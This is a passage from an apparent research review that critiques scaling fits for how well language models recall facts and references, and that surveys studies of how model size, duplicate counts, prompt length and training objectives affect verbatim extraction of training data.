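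SMI avoids this only because it uses size as an exponent, which makes the scale slightly nonlinear. With an exponent of 1.03, no value changes by more than about 0.011. The exponent raised R² by 0.003 to 0.004 on average. Jiang and colleagues correctly report that this gain is statistically significant, since R² rose for every model. But the exponents for all 24 models lie between 1.027 and 1.042, so a fixed exponent of 1.03 would probably have produced nearly the same gain, and the improvement is not evidence that size matters.

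SMI hardly changes with model size, though size should matter when comparing models. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, SMI is 0.486 for a model with 14 million parameters and 0.490 for one with 12 billion. The difference in actual recall was large. Pythia-12B scored at least 20% on 3,269 facts, and Pythia-14M did so on 605. Fitting a separate line for each model accounts for this difference, so the good fit depends on 48 fitted numbers, a slope and an intercept for each model.

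This undermines SMI's stated purpose of estimating a model's accuracy before training. A developer could compute SMI for every fact in advance, but would need the slope and intercept to convert it into an accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues get those by testing the finished model. They report no held-out test, in which the line would be fitted to some of the models and used to predict the accuracy of the others.

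The form of the size term is also somewhat arbitrary. In the 2025 version, the exponent was 1 + 1/Φ, with Φ in billions of parameters. For Pythia-14M, this gives an exponent of about 72, which reduces almost any value to zero. With Φ in millions, the exponent would have been 1.07. The 2026 version used the logarithm of Φ, which removed most of this dependence on units but also most of the effect of size. In both versions, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that size could be included in other ways.

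### One curve for 16 models

Smith and colleagues asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Energy" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". SourceVerify, an automated service, looked up every reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the published record. Each reference received an authenticity score from 0 to 1. Matching fields added to the score, contradicted fields subtracted from it, and fields the service could not confirm counted as zero. Another language model, Kimi K2, rated each reference as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The quality score is authenticity multiplied by relevance.

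The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Their sizes range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where σ is the logistic function, P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. Smith and colleagues define P as the parameter count, but the coefficients only make sense if P is in billions. With the full number, the size term for a model with 8 billion parameters would be 14.7, and the predicted quality would be almost 1 on every topic.

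For a model with 8 billion parameters, log₁₀ 8 is 0.90, so the size term is 1.34. Climate change has about 1,200,000 works, which contribute 0.46 × 6.08, or 2.80. The sum is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, and σ(−1.05) is 0.26. The same calculation for a larger model and for the rarest topic gives:

| Model size | Climate change (1,200,000 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
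|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to the sum, and a tenfold increase in the number of works adds 0.46. A model ten times as large should therefore do as well on a topic with 1,000 works as the smaller model does on one with about 1.6 million. Size alone accounts for 42.1% of the variance in quality, and the number of works accounts for another 17.8 percentage points. The number of works contributes less even though it varies over five powers of ten, compared with fewer than three for model size.

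A straight line in the same two variables has an R² of 0.566, so the S-shape improves the fit only a little and matters mainly at the ends of the curve. At the low end, the models recalled almost nothing. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the service could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

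### The signal-to-noise argument

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. If each concept corresponds to a direction in an N-dimensional space, the directions must overlap once there are more than N concepts. The typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. When the network retrieves one concept, its overlaps with the others act as noise.

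They then assume that the signal for a concept grows as a power of its frequency *f* in the training data, *f*^*b*. The model recalls the concept if the signal is stronger than the noise, so recall depends on the ratio

*f*^*b* / (1/√N) = *f*^*b* · √N

If N grows as a power of the number of parameters, and *f* as a power of the number of works on the topic, the logarithm of this ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, which is the sum inside the formula apart from the constant. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function because it keeps quality between 0 and 1, not because it follows from this argument.

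Smith and colleagues did not measure anything inside the models, so their fit describes only the models' behaviour and gives weak support to the explanation. Their data cannot test the three assumed power laws separately, because the coefficients depend only on combinations of the exponents. Many other explanations in which recall improves with model size and topic frequency would also predict a rising curve. Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with the sigmoid but do not rule out other curves.

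They also compare the slopes within model families with a theoretical reference of 0.41. In three families, the slope is 54 to 59% of that value, and they suggest that models use about half their capacity for things other than facts. The comparison is weak because they get the reference value by setting two unknown exponents to 1, and because it describes the logarithm of the share of concepts recalled, whereas the measured slopes describe the quality score.

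A test within topics gives better evidence that frequency matters, because the result does not depend on how many works a topic has. If models learn famous papers first, the correct references from small models should be the most cited ones, and larger models should add less famous work. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten dense models, the rank correlation between size and median citations was −0.79.

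### Weaknesses of the fit

The number of works on a topic is a poor measure of how often the training data mention any one of them, because a topic with more papers also has more separate facts to learn. Smith and colleagues could not count these mentions because they had no access to the training data. The models also choose which references to give. A model asked about "Health", which has 8.5 million works, can list ten of the most famous papers in medicine, but for rural school dropout it has to find ten among a few dozen. The broad topic would be easier even if every paper appeared equally often in the training data, so part of the effect of S may come from the number of acceptable answers.

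The standard error of the size coefficient, 0.09, is also too small because it treats the 384 combinations of model and topic as independent observations. They come from only 16 models, several of them closely related, and all 24 observations for a model share whatever is unusual about its training. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for this would widen the intervals.

Training differences can outweigh a large difference in size. The formula predicts an average quality of 0.17 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but their measured averages were 0.32 and 0.05, respectively.

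The abstract states that the two variables explain 60% of the variance across the 16 models, "rising to 74–94% within individual families". The higher figures come from a different fit, a straight line for each family that relates model averages to size alone. Fitting the published averages for Llama, Mistral and Qwen this way reproduces the reported slopes. Averaging over the 24 topics removes the variation between topics before the fit, and the same kind of fit across all 16 models gives an R² of 0.794. Llama has six models, Gemma has four, and Mistral and Qwen have three each. With three points, R² would average 0.5 even if size had no effect, so a high R² for Mistral or Qwen is weak evidence that size predicts recall.

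The paper discloses that Matthew Smith, its first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked the service against human judgement without him, and the team released its reference-level data for the open models. The service agreed with the human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings. All the disagreements were real references that it failed to confirm, so its errors make the models look slightly worse than they are. These errors are unlikely to explain why quality rises with size.

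### Extrapolating to other models

Smith and colleagues also graded 22 model runs that they left out of the main fit. They did not use the formula to predict these results topic by topic, but their published data allow a rough test. Several of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each token with only some of the parameters. Smith and colleagues found that total size predicts the recall of such models reasonably well. The table compares measured quality with the formula's prediction from total size, averaged over the 24 topics.

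| Model | Total parameters | Predicted quality | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Three predictions are within 0.03 of the measured value, and two are far too high. The formula was designed for dense models, so this is a harder test than predicting another Llama. Still, a prediction based only on the size of GPT-OSS would have been more than three times its actual score.

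The formula is worse at predicting which topics DeepSeek V4 Pro recalls well. It predicts that quality will rise from 0.56 on the rarest topic to 0.94 on the most common, but the rank correlation between measured quality and the number of works was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model's high scores on nearly all topics, which leave little variation to predict. With about ten references per topic, sampling noise could also hide a moderate trend.

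DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on the rarest topic. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarest topic too. Their printed coefficients give a smaller number. A quality of 0.90 requires the sum inside σ to be 2.20, so

log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69) / 1.48 = 4.52

and P is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Rounding in the coefficients could raise this to 35 trillion at most, so it does not explain the gap.

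The uncertainty in the fit matters more than this discrepancy. Changing the size coefficient by one standard error in either direction, with the other coefficients fixed, moves the estimate to 18 or 66 trillion parameters. These figures also depend on the curve continuing unchanged to models about 45 to 160 times as large as the largest one in the fit.

### Is there an upper limit on recall?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that there is probably an upper limit on the facts a model can retain from pretraining alone. At the highest SMI, accuracy was about 0.53 for BLOOM-176B, 0.58 for GPT-NeoX-20B, 0.59 for Pythia-12B and 0.63 for their own 13-billion-parameter model. BLOOM-176B is the largest of the four but had the lowest accuracy, so differences in training evidently matter more here than size.

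In the 2025 version, the limit was around 80%, at the top of a scale that ended at I(s,o) = 1. Even if two names always appeared together, I(s,o) could not exceed 0.53, and real facts are far below that, so the 80% came from extending a line beyond any possible data. The 2026 version does not state where its scale ends. If it ends at the highest value among the tested facts, its limits, which are lower, describe how well the models did on the most frequent and specific of those facts.

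Jiang and colleagues sampled completions at a temperature of 0.7, which could by itself keep accuracy well below 100%. This temperature makes likely tokens somewhat likelier but still lets the model choose others. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% and one wrong answer 40% would be right in about 64% of samples at this temperature, but every time under greedy decoding. An accuracy of 60% can therefore mean that the model usually ranks the correct answer first.

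Some of the 20 wordings are also odd. For birthplaces, Jiang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model was right 19% of the time with the worst wording, 28% with the best, and 23% on average across all 20. Other prompts have several true completions, only one of which is counted as correct. The researchers attribute the scatter in accuracy at high SMI to rare wordings, but they do not adjust the upper limit for this.

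The scoring can also be too generous. Pythia-14M scored at least 80% on 598 facts and between 20% and 80% on only seven. The next three sizes of Pythia also scored at least 80% on exactly 598 facts. Models this small can recall very little, so these are probably facts whose answer appears in the question, such as the location of a company named after its city.

Newer models also exceed the proposed limit. Gemini-3-Pro did so on popular facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, although that test used different questions. The limits of 0.53 to 0.63 therefore apply to a particular test of older models.

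Smith and colleagues use a logistic function, so predicted recall approaches 1 as P grows. If their formula holds, a large enough model could recall references on any topic, though the size required may be impractical. The best closed models scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, so those scores are not a ceiling either.

Relevance accounts for part of the remaining gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest authenticity, 0.924, but a quality of 0.806. Of the 0.194 it lost, 0.076 came from errors in the references and 0.118 from references that were not fully relevant. The loss from relevance may be greater on narrow topics. If a model answers the question on rural school dropout with ten real papers on school dropout in general, and the judge rates each as partly relevant, its quality cannot exceed 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.43 on that topic could therefore reflect poor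 recall, a strict definition of the topic, or a shortage of suitable papers. Its authenticity score on that topic would help distinguish poor recall from the other two explanations.

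## How do repetition, model size and prompt length affect verbatim extraction?

In the founding study of how verbatim extraction scales, Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that the share of passages a model reproduced exactly rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies in the training data, and of prompt length. Later work on other models supports the effect of size most consistently. Extra copies also increase extraction in most models, but the shape of the curve depends on the training method. A longer prompt can make extraction less likely.

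### A sample balanced by copies and length

Carlini and colleagues mainly studied four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Testing every passage in the Pile on the largest model would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor. A random sample of 50,000 passages would have been quick to test but would have included hardly any passages with hundreds of copies, because such passages are rare in the corpus.

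The researchers therefore used a suffix array to find passages by duplicate count. They divided the counts into narrow ranges, such as 6 to 8 copies and 724 to 861 copies, and drew 1,000 passages from each range. They repeated this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, collecting about 500,000 passages in all. They then gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens and checked whether it generated those 50 exactly.

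This sample can show how extraction changes with the number of copies, but it greatly overstates how much of the corpus a model can recite. Suppose 99% of the passages in a corpus have few copies and a model can recite 1% of them, while the other 1% have many copies and it can recite 60% of those. The model can then recite 1.6% of the corpus, but it could recite 30.5% of a sample with equal numbers of passages from both groups.

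The size of each effect also depends on the sample. Carlini and colleagues also tested 100,000 randomly chosen passages. With 950 tokens of prompt, the largest model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%. This was a gain of 1.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size, compared with 19 points in the balanced sample. A random sample consists mainly of passages with few copies, which even the largest model rarely completes, so increasing model size raises the completion rate only slightly.

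### The three trends

The gain of 19 points per tenfold increase in model size equals 5.7 points per doubling. Larger models reproduced most of the passages that smaller ones did, plus others. In one comparison, the smallest model completed 4,812 passages and the largest completed 14,792, including 94% of those 4,812. Some of the larger models' completions counted as failures because they corrected errors in the text. For example, one passage ended with "United Kingdo". The smallest model reproduced the error, but the two largest wrote "United Kingdom" and were marked wrong.

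Extraction also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 copies to about 900. At 100 copies, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of passages from a 150-token prompt. The scoring probably understates this trend, because a common opening may have several continuations in the corpus and the test accepted only the one from the sampled passage. In a separate check on passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched that continuation, while 32.6% appeared after the same prompt somewhere in the Pile. The gap widened as copies increased, reaching 28.4 percentage points at 2,200 copies.

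Some passages did not follow the trend. The largest model reproduced a few that had only two copies, mostly text that is easy to continue, such as repetitive code. It did not exactly reproduce others that had thousands of copies, though many of these outputs differed from the original only in unimportant characters.

For the largest model, 33% of the balanced sample was extractable with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt, an increase of about 10 percentage points per doubling of prompt length. Extraction was therefore about twice as likely with the longer prompt, although Carlini and colleagues' introduction describes extraction with longer prompts as "orders of magnitude easier". To check whether long passages are simply easier to memorise, they compared passages of different lengths with the same number of copies. The results depended on the length of the prompt and hardly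 at all on the length of the passage.

### What the GPT-2 comparison rules out

GPT-2 scored 6% on these prompts, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, so guessing accounts for little of the extraction. Larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly any better on these passages than smaller ones, so the rise with size in GPT-Neo must come mostly from having trained on the text rather than from better guessing.

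The control is less reassuring for prompt length, because it shows that part of the benefit of longer prompts does not come from memorization. On the random sample, GPT-2 was nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of prompt as with 50, although it had not trained on the Pile. A long prompt evidently makes some text easier to guess, perhaps because it already contains the pattern that the continuation follows.

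From the random sample, Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from the largest GPT-2. This figure is cautious, because with 950 tokens of prompt the larger model completed 7% of passages and GPT-2 completed 2%, so at least 5% were extractable only from the larger model. One percent of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes, although this probably includes many copies of the same passages. An earlier attack on GPT-2, which did not use prompts from the model's 40 gigabytes of training data, found only about 600 memorised passages.

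### Where the straight lines must bend

These straight lines, like the log-linear law for accuracy, cannot continue indefinitely. If a model with 1.3 billion parameters recites 40% of the balanced sample and each tenfold increase in size adds 19 points, the line reaches 0% at about 10 million parameters and 100% at about 1.9 trillion.

Both curves below pass through the two published figures for prompt length, 33% at 50 tokens and 65% at 450. The curves differ little in the middle but a lot at the ends.

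| Prompt length (tokens) | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8% | 8% |
| 50 | 33% | 33% |
| 150 | 49% | 49% |
| 450 | 65% | 65% |
| 7,200 | 105% | 91% |

Differences between passages can explain the bend in the curve. Under greedy decoding, a model either reproduces a given passage or does not. If each passage becomes extractable at its own threshold of copies, model size or prompt length, the curve shows the share of passages that have passed their threshold. It rises fastest where many thresholds lie close together and flattens at the top because few passages are left to extract.

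### Training without the duplicates

Passages with many copies may also be easier to recite for other reasons, so removing copies and retraining is a stronger test of the effect of repetition. Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt.

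In the first model's output, 1.9% of the tokens were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.19%, and removing repeated strings instead reduced it to 0.14%. Removing repeated strings deleted only about 7% of C4, so most of the copying came from a small part of the corpus. After a second pass through the data, the reductions were smaller, about sixfold and ninefold. Neither method made the models worse at predicting new text overall.

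Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated a million samples from each of two models and counted the different 400-character strings that came from the training data. Deduplication reduced the count about twentyfold. Lee and colleagues had trained both models as part of their set of three, so the result confirms the effect with another measure but does not replicate it in new models.

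### How log-linear and superlinear growth can both hold

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel also measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate a training string without a prompt. They calculated the expected number of times a model would generate each 100-character string if it wrote as much text as it had trained on. A model that had memorised its training data perfectly would generate each string as many times as it appears in that data. The models they tested generated strings much less often, but how often they did so rose faster than the number of copies. They generated a string with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a string with one.

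They called this relation superlinear, because multiplying the copies by ten multiplies the generations by more than ten. At first sight, it contradicts the log-linear trend, in which each additional copy matters less than the one before. But the vertical axes measure different things. Carlini and colleagues plotted the percentage of passages that a model completes when prompted, and Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel plotted the expected number of unprompted generations on a logarithmic scale. These invented figures satisfy both trends:

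| Copies | Expected generations without a prompt | Share extractable with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 35% |

Each tenfold increase in copies multiplies the generations by 1,000 and adds 15 points to the extractable share.

Token probabilities help explain why the two measures behave differently. The probability of generating a passage by random sampling is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 80%, the model will produce the whole passage about once in 70,000 attempts. At 90%, it will do so about once in 194, or 360 times as often. Greedy decoding produces the passage in both cases, because the correct token is the most probable one at every step. Extra copies can therefore greatly increase the number of generations without changing the extractable share.

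The superlinear trend must also slow down eventually. If the pattern in the table continued to 1,000 copies, the model would generate the string 10,000 times, ten times as often as it appears in the training data.

Some of the steepness may come from the kind of text that gets copied, since licences and website templates have many copies and are also predictable. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the number of times a string was expected to be generated, whatever its duplicate count. By comparison, a thousandfold rise for every tenfold increase in copies is an eightfold rise per doubling. More passes increase exposure without changing the text, so their smaller effect is consistent with differences between passages causing some of the trend. However, a second pass also differs from a second copy in other ways, including when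 the model encounters it. Experiments such as *Hubble* (2025), in which researchers insert passages a chosen number of times, separate repetition from the type of text more cleanly.

### Weaker trends in T5, deduplicated C4 and OPT

Carlini and colleagues repeated their tests on three other groups of models. One group, the T5 models, had 77 million to 11 billion parameters and had trained on C4 by learning to restore the 15% of tokens deleted from a passage, using the remaining text. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model restored every missing token.

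Larger T5 models memorised more than smaller ones, but at much lower rates than GPT-Neo. The 3-billion-parameter T5 memorised 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo memorised 53.6%. The corpora and tests were different, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training T5 to fill gaps in text.

T5's memorisation rate also did not rise steadily with the number of copies. The model memorised at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the drop. Carlini and colleagues read the passages and found that many in the group with fewer copies were mostly whitespace, which is easy to predict. Duplicate counts do not account for how predictable a passage is.

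They then tested the three models from Lee and colleagues' experiment on passages that had been repeated in the original C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, removing repeated strings reduced extraction from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies. Passages that originally had at least 408 copies were still the most extractable, probably because the deduplication had missed variants.

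A model can sometimes complete a sequence even when its training data contains no exact copy. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model. It could still complete more than 60% of them, though each test required only 25 tokens.

The OPT models showed nearly the same trends as GPT-Neo, but the effects were orders of magnitude smaller. Even OPT with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than GPT-Neo with 125 million. OPT's developers had trained it on a deduplicated corpus that only partly overlaps with the Pile. Carlini and colleagues did not have that corpus, so they could not tell whether careful data preparation and training had reduced memorisation or whether even a slight change in the data can greatly alter which passages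 a model memorises.

### Changing what the model learns to predict

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares fill-in-the-middle training with ordinary left-to-right training in two otherwise matched 3-billion-parameter models. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, then puts the middle last, so the model learns to write it using the text on both sides. DeepSeek-V3 and several coding models use this method. Both models in the experiment trained on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times.

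The main test gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and measured its probability of producing the next 32 tokens exactly. A span counted as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, a looser criterion than greedy decoding. Left-to-right training produced 3,279 extractable spans and fill-in-the-middle training produced 2,230, less than 1% of the spans tested in each case.

Left-to-right and fill-in-the-middle training differed more in how extraction grew with repetition than in total extraction. With left-to-right training, additional copies had diminishing returns, as the log-linear trend predicts. With fill-in-the-middle training, extraction was very rare at low counts but grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and at 128 copies it was higher than with left-to-right training. Longer spans had to be repeated more times before fill-in-the-middle extraction overtook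 left-to-right extraction.

The researchers' explanation is that left-to-right training presents every copy in the same order, so repetition strengthens one long continuation, while fill-in-the-middle training cuts each copy at different points, so repetition strengthens many partial ones. The test may also have put the fill-in-the-middle model at a disadvantage, because its training had rearranged all the book excerpts and the prompts were ordinary text.

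Von Arx and Dieudonné also tested the model in its rearranged format, with 100 tokens of context divided between the two sides of the gap. Text before the gap was more useful. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, was 28 when all the context came before the gap and 60 when all of it came after.

Another training objective, goldfish loss, can suppress extraction almost entirely. It leaves the same few tokens out of the loss calculation each time a passage appears, so the model never learns to predict them in that context. The model may then get those tokens wrong when generating the passage, and a wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

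Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with and without Goldfish loss, which left out 2% of tokens. They measured how much of the original 500-token continuation appeared in the output in the right order, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0.18 and a perfect copy scores 1. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model with standard training scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the model with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The two models performed similarly on general benchmarks.

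*Apertus* (2025) reports results for open models trained with Goldfish loss at a larger scale. Neither the 8-billion- nor the 70-billion-parameter model showed verbatim memorisation of inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures and with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. Any forecast of extraction from repetition and model size therefore assumes a particular training objective.

### Size and repetition in newer open models

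*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) reports the broadest test of model size. The researchers gave 20 models from six families 32 tokens of training text and counted how often each model reproduced the next 32. Within families, larger models memorised more, and the relation was nearly linear.

Chen and colleagues' results form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so multiplying the model's size by ten multiplies the memorisation rate by a constant factor. In Carlini and colleagues' results, where only the size axis is logarithmic, the same increase adds a constant number of percentage points. A single logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of model size could account for both. Near its lower end, this curve is almost straight on two logarithmic axes, and most of the rates that Chen and colleagues measured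 were low. At the much higher rates in the balanced sample of 2022, the curve would be close to straight with only the size axis logarithmic.

Model size is a poor predictor of extraction rates across model families. The rates differed by up to a factor of 100, from almost 10% for StarCoder, which was trained only on code, to far less for the first OLMo models. OLMo 3 memorised a smaller share of its training data than OLMo 2 at the same size. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger corpus.

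Other studies also find that larger models memorise more, with two exceptions. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, exact memorisation rose from 0.32% in a 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT to 1.56% in a 13-billion-parameter one. In the mT5 family, which has a T5-like architecture, the largest model tested memorised less than a smaller one. The researchers suspect that unstable training was the cause.

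The other exception is that a 405-billion-parameter Llama model memorised new documents more slowly than two 70-billion-parameter models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training Llama models on a set of documents. After six passes, the two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67% of the documents on average. The larger model was slower even though it could already recite more than 10% of the control documents before the experiment. The paper used the same training settings for every size, which probably did not suit the largest.

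The effect of repetition also appears in newer models with standard training. Xu and colleagues found that substantial recitation began at about 64 exposures for a 1-billion-parameter model, 32 for a 3-billion one and 16 for an 8-billion one. This looks more like a threshold than a steady log-linear rise. With 500 tokens of prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.19 after 8 exposures, hardly better than for unrelated text, but 0.89 after 64. Reproducing 500 tokens is harder than reproducing 50, which may explain why the models recited so little after few exposures.

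Results from models with fully public training data are similar. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete corpora of three models, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. When given no prompt, or only a single common word, the models copied mostly duplicated licences, code and templates.

Xiong and colleagues say it is an open question whether a given number of copies has the same effect on every kind of text. Chen and colleagues found that code and other highly structured text made up about three quarters of what the Pythia models memorised, at every size they report. Ordinary prose rose from 5.5% of the total at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion. These figures do not take duplicate counts into account, so structured text may dominate because it has more copies or because it is easier to predict.

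### When a longer prompt does not help

The effect of prompt length has the weakest support of the three, though the 2022 result does hold over short ranges of prompt length. *Shared Path* reports that memorisation increases with prompt length across prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens, with a few exceptions. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon families with prompts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. With longer prompts, more of the extractable passages could still be extracted when the prompt was surrounded by unrelated text.

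Xu and colleagues tested prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens. When the prompt came from the very beginning of a training sequence, the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters recited the most with about 50 tokens and less with longer prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well at every length. Recitation fell sharply when the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens into the sequence. Longer prompts then helped, but never enough to match prompts from the beginning.

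Xu and colleagues suggest that models rely on the first tokens of a training sequence as an anchor for what follows. This may also explain why Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts steadily improved extraction. Carlini and colleagues selected passages by their positions in the corpus as a whole, so most probably came from the middle of a training sequence, where Xu and colleagues also found that more context helps.

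In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated sequence with unrelated book text and repeated the rest as often as before. When prompted with text from the repeated part, even the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.18 after 128 exposures, no better than for unrelated text. Its perplexity on the correct continuation still fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so it had learned something about the passages. The same number of exact copies can produce almost perfect recitation or none at all, depending on where the copies appear in the training sequences.

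## How much does the measured extraction rate depend on the test?

The measured extraction rate depends on the test as well as the model. Carlini and colleagues checked how much two of their own choices affected it. They had used greedy decoding, which commits to one token at a time and so can miss the text with the highest overall probability. Beam search extends many candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable one. Switching to it with 100 candidates raised the extraction rate by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. Changing what counted as a match had a larger effect. The rate for passages with 100 copies roughly doubled when they accepted a match anywhere in the training data.

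### Counting what a model would produce in many attempts

Beam search still gives one answer per prompt. Deployed models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so repeating a prompt can produce different answers. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how many attempts it would take to obtain a passage.

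Let *q* be the probability that one sample reproduces the passage exactly. One run of the model over the passage gives the probability of every token, and their product is *q*, so the measurement costs no more than a greedy test. A single sample fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent samples all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

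If each sample has a chance *q* of reproducing a passage, the number of samples *n* needed to reproduce it at least once with probability *p* is at least log(1 − *p*)/log(1 − *q*). If *q* is 1% and *p* is 90%, the formula gives 229.1, so it takes 230 samples. If *q* is 0.1%, it takes 2,302. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates agreed with it.

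Greedy decoding can miss a passage because of a single token. In one example, Pythia-12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked the next one second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the passage, although every later token would have ranked first if it had chosen the right one. The passage had a *q* of 16.2%, so a user would obtain it after about six attempts on average, but a greedy test records a failure.

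Hayes and colleagues measured extraction on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each email and tested whether it produced the next 50. They sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Some passages contain a token outside those 40, so the model can never produce them, and the extraction rate stays below 100% however many samples are drawn. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

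| | Greedy decoding | Maximum by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia-12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |
| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| Factor gained per tenfold increase in size | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The sampling maximum exceeds the greedy rate by 7.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger. A slope fitted to the greedy results in percentage points would therefore greatly understate how fast the sampling maximum rises with model size. A slope fitted on two logarithmic axes would overstate it, because the maximum starts higher and grows by a smaller factor. These slopes are only illustrations, since they rest on two model sizes, but they show that a slope fitted to one test does not carry over to another.

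In a test on phone numbers that appear repeatedly in the Pile, the gap between greedy decoding and sampling also widened as the number of repetitions increased. Log-linear trends fitted to greedy results therefore describe only passages in which the model ranks the correct token first at every step. The number of passages a user could extract by sampling repeatedly may grow at a different rate.

The sampling maximum overestimates what users see. Even when Pythia-2.8B generated 500,000 samples per email, only 4.4% of the emails had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced. That is about half the model's maximum rate. The greedy rate is also too high when there are only a few samples. It took about 17 samples per email for the share with at least an even chance of being reproduced to approach the greedy rate.

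The choice of test can even change which of two models has the higher extraction rate. On the emails, Pythia-1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate with sampling, at every number of samples that Hayes and colleagues compared.

### Short passages and lucky guesses

A more permissive test also gives a model more chances to guess a passage it has not memorized. Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on emails that Pythia was not trained on. With 500,000 samples per email, Pythia-2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the passage for 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails, so guessing explains little of the result for 50-token passages.

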